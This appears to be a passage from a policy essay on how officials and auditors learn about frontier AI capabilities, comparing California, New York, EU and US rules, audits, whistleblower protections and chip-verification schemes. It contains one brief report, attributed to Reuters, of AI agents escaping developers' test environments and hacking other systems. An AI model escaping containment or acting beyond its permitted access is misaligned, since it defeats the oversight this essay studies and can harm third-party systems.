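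Companies reasonably object that details of a model family, or of how they divide their compute, could reveal a new training run to rivals long before release. News that one company had moved compute into automated research could also push the others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can publish such details after a delay, publish only rounded or relative figures, and give the rest to regulators or to testers who have signed confidentiality agreements. This would probably protect the secrets, but it would also limit any warning to a few officials. Public warnings about DeepSeek either failed to reach American policymakers or failed to persuade them, and a confidential report has even fewer readers who could urge policymakers to act.

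A developer could also understate what its models can do. Charnock and colleagues concede that reports are hard to check, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because a false report leaves a written record. The legal penalty adds little deterrence. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, and its rules on internal use apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so each fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

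### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers of these models must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including from internal use. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments and any outside testing. They may remove trade secrets and details that would harm security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

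Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public does not see these summaries, because only staff with a specific need to know may read them and the state's public records law exempts them. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the secure portal for submitting the summaries, and members of the public can use the same portal to report serious incidents.

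The summaries cover risk, so an official who reads one may learn little about capability. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escape control. If an internal model doubled the speed of a company's research, the company could honestly conclude that none of this was likely and report almost nothing about the speedup.

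The definition of a frontier model is another weak point, because it depends on compute. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about two-thirds of the threshold, but marked the estimate as speculative. If that is right, one of the strongest models of 2025 would not have counted as a frontier model. A more efficient training method, which satellites cannot detect, could also take a model out of the law's reach. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027.

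New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of California's text, including the compute threshold, but gives officials somewhat more power. Developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and fund its running costs. The office must approve any reporting schedule other than a quarterly one. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

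New York's office may also share the summaries of internal risk with other government bodies. California's equivalent clause covers incident reports and employees' reports, but not the summaries. A California official who read something alarming in a summary would have no express authority to send it to federal officials who could act on it.

### What the European Union can demand

European officials are entitled to learn much more. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act (European Commission, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their obligations. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant companies have signed. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions.

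The report covers how the company trained the model, how it uses the model to develop others, and every test result that bears on serious risk, with at least five random samples from each test. The company must also outline the techniques it plans to use over the next six months and how its future models may differ. It has to tell the office about any development that materially changes the risks. The Code's examples include new model designs that greatly improve computing efficiency. Jason Ross Arnold worried that American spies would miss such a design in a Chinese laboratory, whereas a European official could in principle read about one in a company's disclosures.

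The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The full report is due when a company puts a model on the market, so a company that keeps its best model to itself never has to submit one for that model. The law does require a developer to notify the Commission earlier, once it knows that a model in development belongs to the most advanced class. For the strongest models on the market, signatories update their reports at least every six months unless little has changed. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would more than triple in six months.

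The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission says it can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require safety measures, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model if a company's answers are inadequate or the office's panel of scientists raises an alert, and that its access can extend to source code. The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Next Web notes that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer.

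The Commission prefers to start with informal talks, which it planned to continue and perhaps intensify. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because AI agents had escaped from both companies' test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest for models that a company uses only in its own research.

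### What Washington can see

The US federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's earlier analysis still called the result licensing in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

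Thirty days of access before release helps a government repair its own computer systems if a model is good at hacking, but it is less useful for strategic warning. If a company's staff use a model for four months before release, officials see it only in the last month, and if the company never plans to release it, officials get no access under this rule.

| Rule | What anyone can read | What only officials receive | Does it reach a model that stays inside? |
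|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, report at each release | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Yes, as a summary of risk |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The same, with faster incident reports | Yes, as a summary of risk |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries where necessary | Almost unredacted reports, six-month plans, notable new methods | Partly, through notice that development is under way |
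| US voluntary framework | Very little | Access up to 30 days before release | No |

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

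The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce surprise, because it would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see a model before anyone decided to release it. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would double about five times in that time.

These rules work only if officials can understand what they receive. California's summaries go to an office that mainly responds to disasters. IFP thinks American policymakers are poorly equipped to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and wants Congress to give CAISI, the federal testing centre, at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials. New York's levy on developers is another way to pay for expertise, but it makes the state's office financially dependent on the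 companies it oversees.

### Auditors and their access

Outside testers can check claims that officials would otherwise have to take on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system modelled partly on financial auditing, in which independent experts read confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. They want auditors to examine whole companies, including their internal models, because a model can do harm even if it is never released to customers.

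Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which describe how much an audit can prove. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now. So an audit today can catch mistakes and vague wording, as METR did with "not yet by a factor of 2", but would probably not expose a company determined to hide a model.

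Companies worry that testers will leak their secrets, or that thieves will steal them from testers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study that Google supported, and sorted the dangers into seven kinds, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities from what a tester sees, and access that continues after the test is over. The danger grows with the depth of access, which ranges from sending a model questions and reading its answers to inspecting its parameters and training data. Hurel and colleagues describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for fear of theft, leaving testers without the information they need.

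Their remedies are ordinary security practices, such as giving each tester only the access the work requires and ending it on a fixed date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. These measures are plausible because companies already show secrets to financial auditors and prospective buyers.

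Outside testers also have secrets to protect, because a company that kept their questions could train its next model on them, which would ruin the test. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Anthropic gave outside evaluators access on terms that prevented the company from storing their test material.

Dependence on the company's goodwill is harder to fix. When Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review, Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, but readers know this only because METR's terms allowed it to tell them. METR had better terms for the November assessment. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, and removed a great deal, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it was trying to remove information that could speed up other developers.

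Even a national legislature has had no more success than the public in getting the full assessment. The chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for it, and the company declined on 4 December. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that some material should stay unpublished, but argued that the company could still share it with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic's reason is a fair one, since the evidence would be useful to competitors. But withholding it means that the people with the most reason to want a warning have to accept METR's judgement without being able to check it.

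Brundage and colleagues would reduce this dependence with rules against shopping for a friendly auditor and a public body that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. They also want alternatives to the usual practice of companies paying for their own audits. The EU's Code already goes a little further on publication by protecting independent testers who follow a company's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

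Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a model can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so they want automated monitoring between full audits. Giving an auditor continuous access would be the closest AI equivalent to daily satellite passes. No company has yet agreed to such access on terms it could not later withdraw.

### Whistleblowers

Employees do not need the company's consent to go to the authorities. California's law forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of that law. These employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on any investigation, and show the reports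 to their directors every quarter.

The protection is strong in court. An employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway.

But the law covers only the few employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher who discovers a much better training method is probably not one of them, and the discovery would not be a specific danger to the public anyway. Other employees can still report breaches of the law under California's general whistleblower rules, but a large unannounced advance breaks no law. The statute protects people who report danger or wrongdoing, but most strategic surprises in AI would begin as research successes.

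New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. The EU's Code lists freedom from retaliation as one example of a healthy company culture, which is weaker than banning retaliation. IFP wants Congress to pass federal whistleblower protections.

An insider's report can also be wrong, as some employees' first claims about Mythos Preview were. Officials would need several reports, or the power to request the company's test results, before they could act. California lets its Attorney General pass employees' reports to the federal government, so one employee's warning could reach someone able to check it.

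### Laboratories in a rival state

American and European rules give officials almost no access to Chinese government laboratories. The EU can question a Chinese company that offers a model in Europe, but a laboratory that offers none there does not have to answer. California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would exclude many Chinese models even if the state could enforce its law abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of that amount.

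Disclosure can even widen the gap, because anything American companies publish about their internal models is as useful to Chinese analysts as to American ones, and China has no matching duty to publish. This is a good argument for sending the most sensitive reports only to officials, though doing so would leave out private analysts.

Published models remain the best public source on China's AI capabilities because evaluators such as CAISI can test them without anyone's permission. But these tests reveal nothing about models that a laboratory has kept back.

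Governments can learn about such a model through espionage, which private analysts cannot lawfully do. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies improve their collection and analysis of foreign AI development, and find ways to monitor other countries' compute without their cooperation. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in national intelligence because a state can use it alone and has long practice in it, but they point out that it is adversarial and that other countries cannot easily verify its findings. The French and German governments, for example, did not believe intelligence warnings before the invasion of Ukraine.

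The remaining option is agreement between rivals. IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

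Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared use of a large group of chips was what the owner claimed, and that no large use went undeclared, which includes searching for hidden data centres. To check declared uses, they could use a device that intercepts the data passing between chips and compares it with the owner's description of the computation. They could also rerun parts of the computation on a small cluster that both sides trusted, and use power sensors to check that the declared work accounted for all the electricity. Engineers have not yet built or tested much of this equipment. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but they work badly if only a few loyal people know about a violation.

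Such checks can expose secrets along with violations. To confirm that a rival trained the model it declared, an inspector has to identify the model, the data and the code, and anyone who can read the code can learn the method. A device that copies the traffic between chips might let its owner reconstruct the model. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same problem with shipyard inspections, and it is one reason they put AI in their "dead zone".

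Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the devices, which would analyse the data confidentially and show inspectors little more than whether the owner had complied. If this worked, a state could prove that it had kept to a limit without showing how it trains its models. But inspectors would also get no warning if a laboratory discovered a far better method while obeying every rule.

An agreement could narrow this gap by requiring tests of what a model can do, such as how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The other side would then learn from a failed test that a rival had exceeded a limit, but only for abilities the negotiators had thought to list. Negotiators could repeat the mistake Schelling saw in officials before Pearl Harbor, who had fixed their attention on a few familiar dangers.
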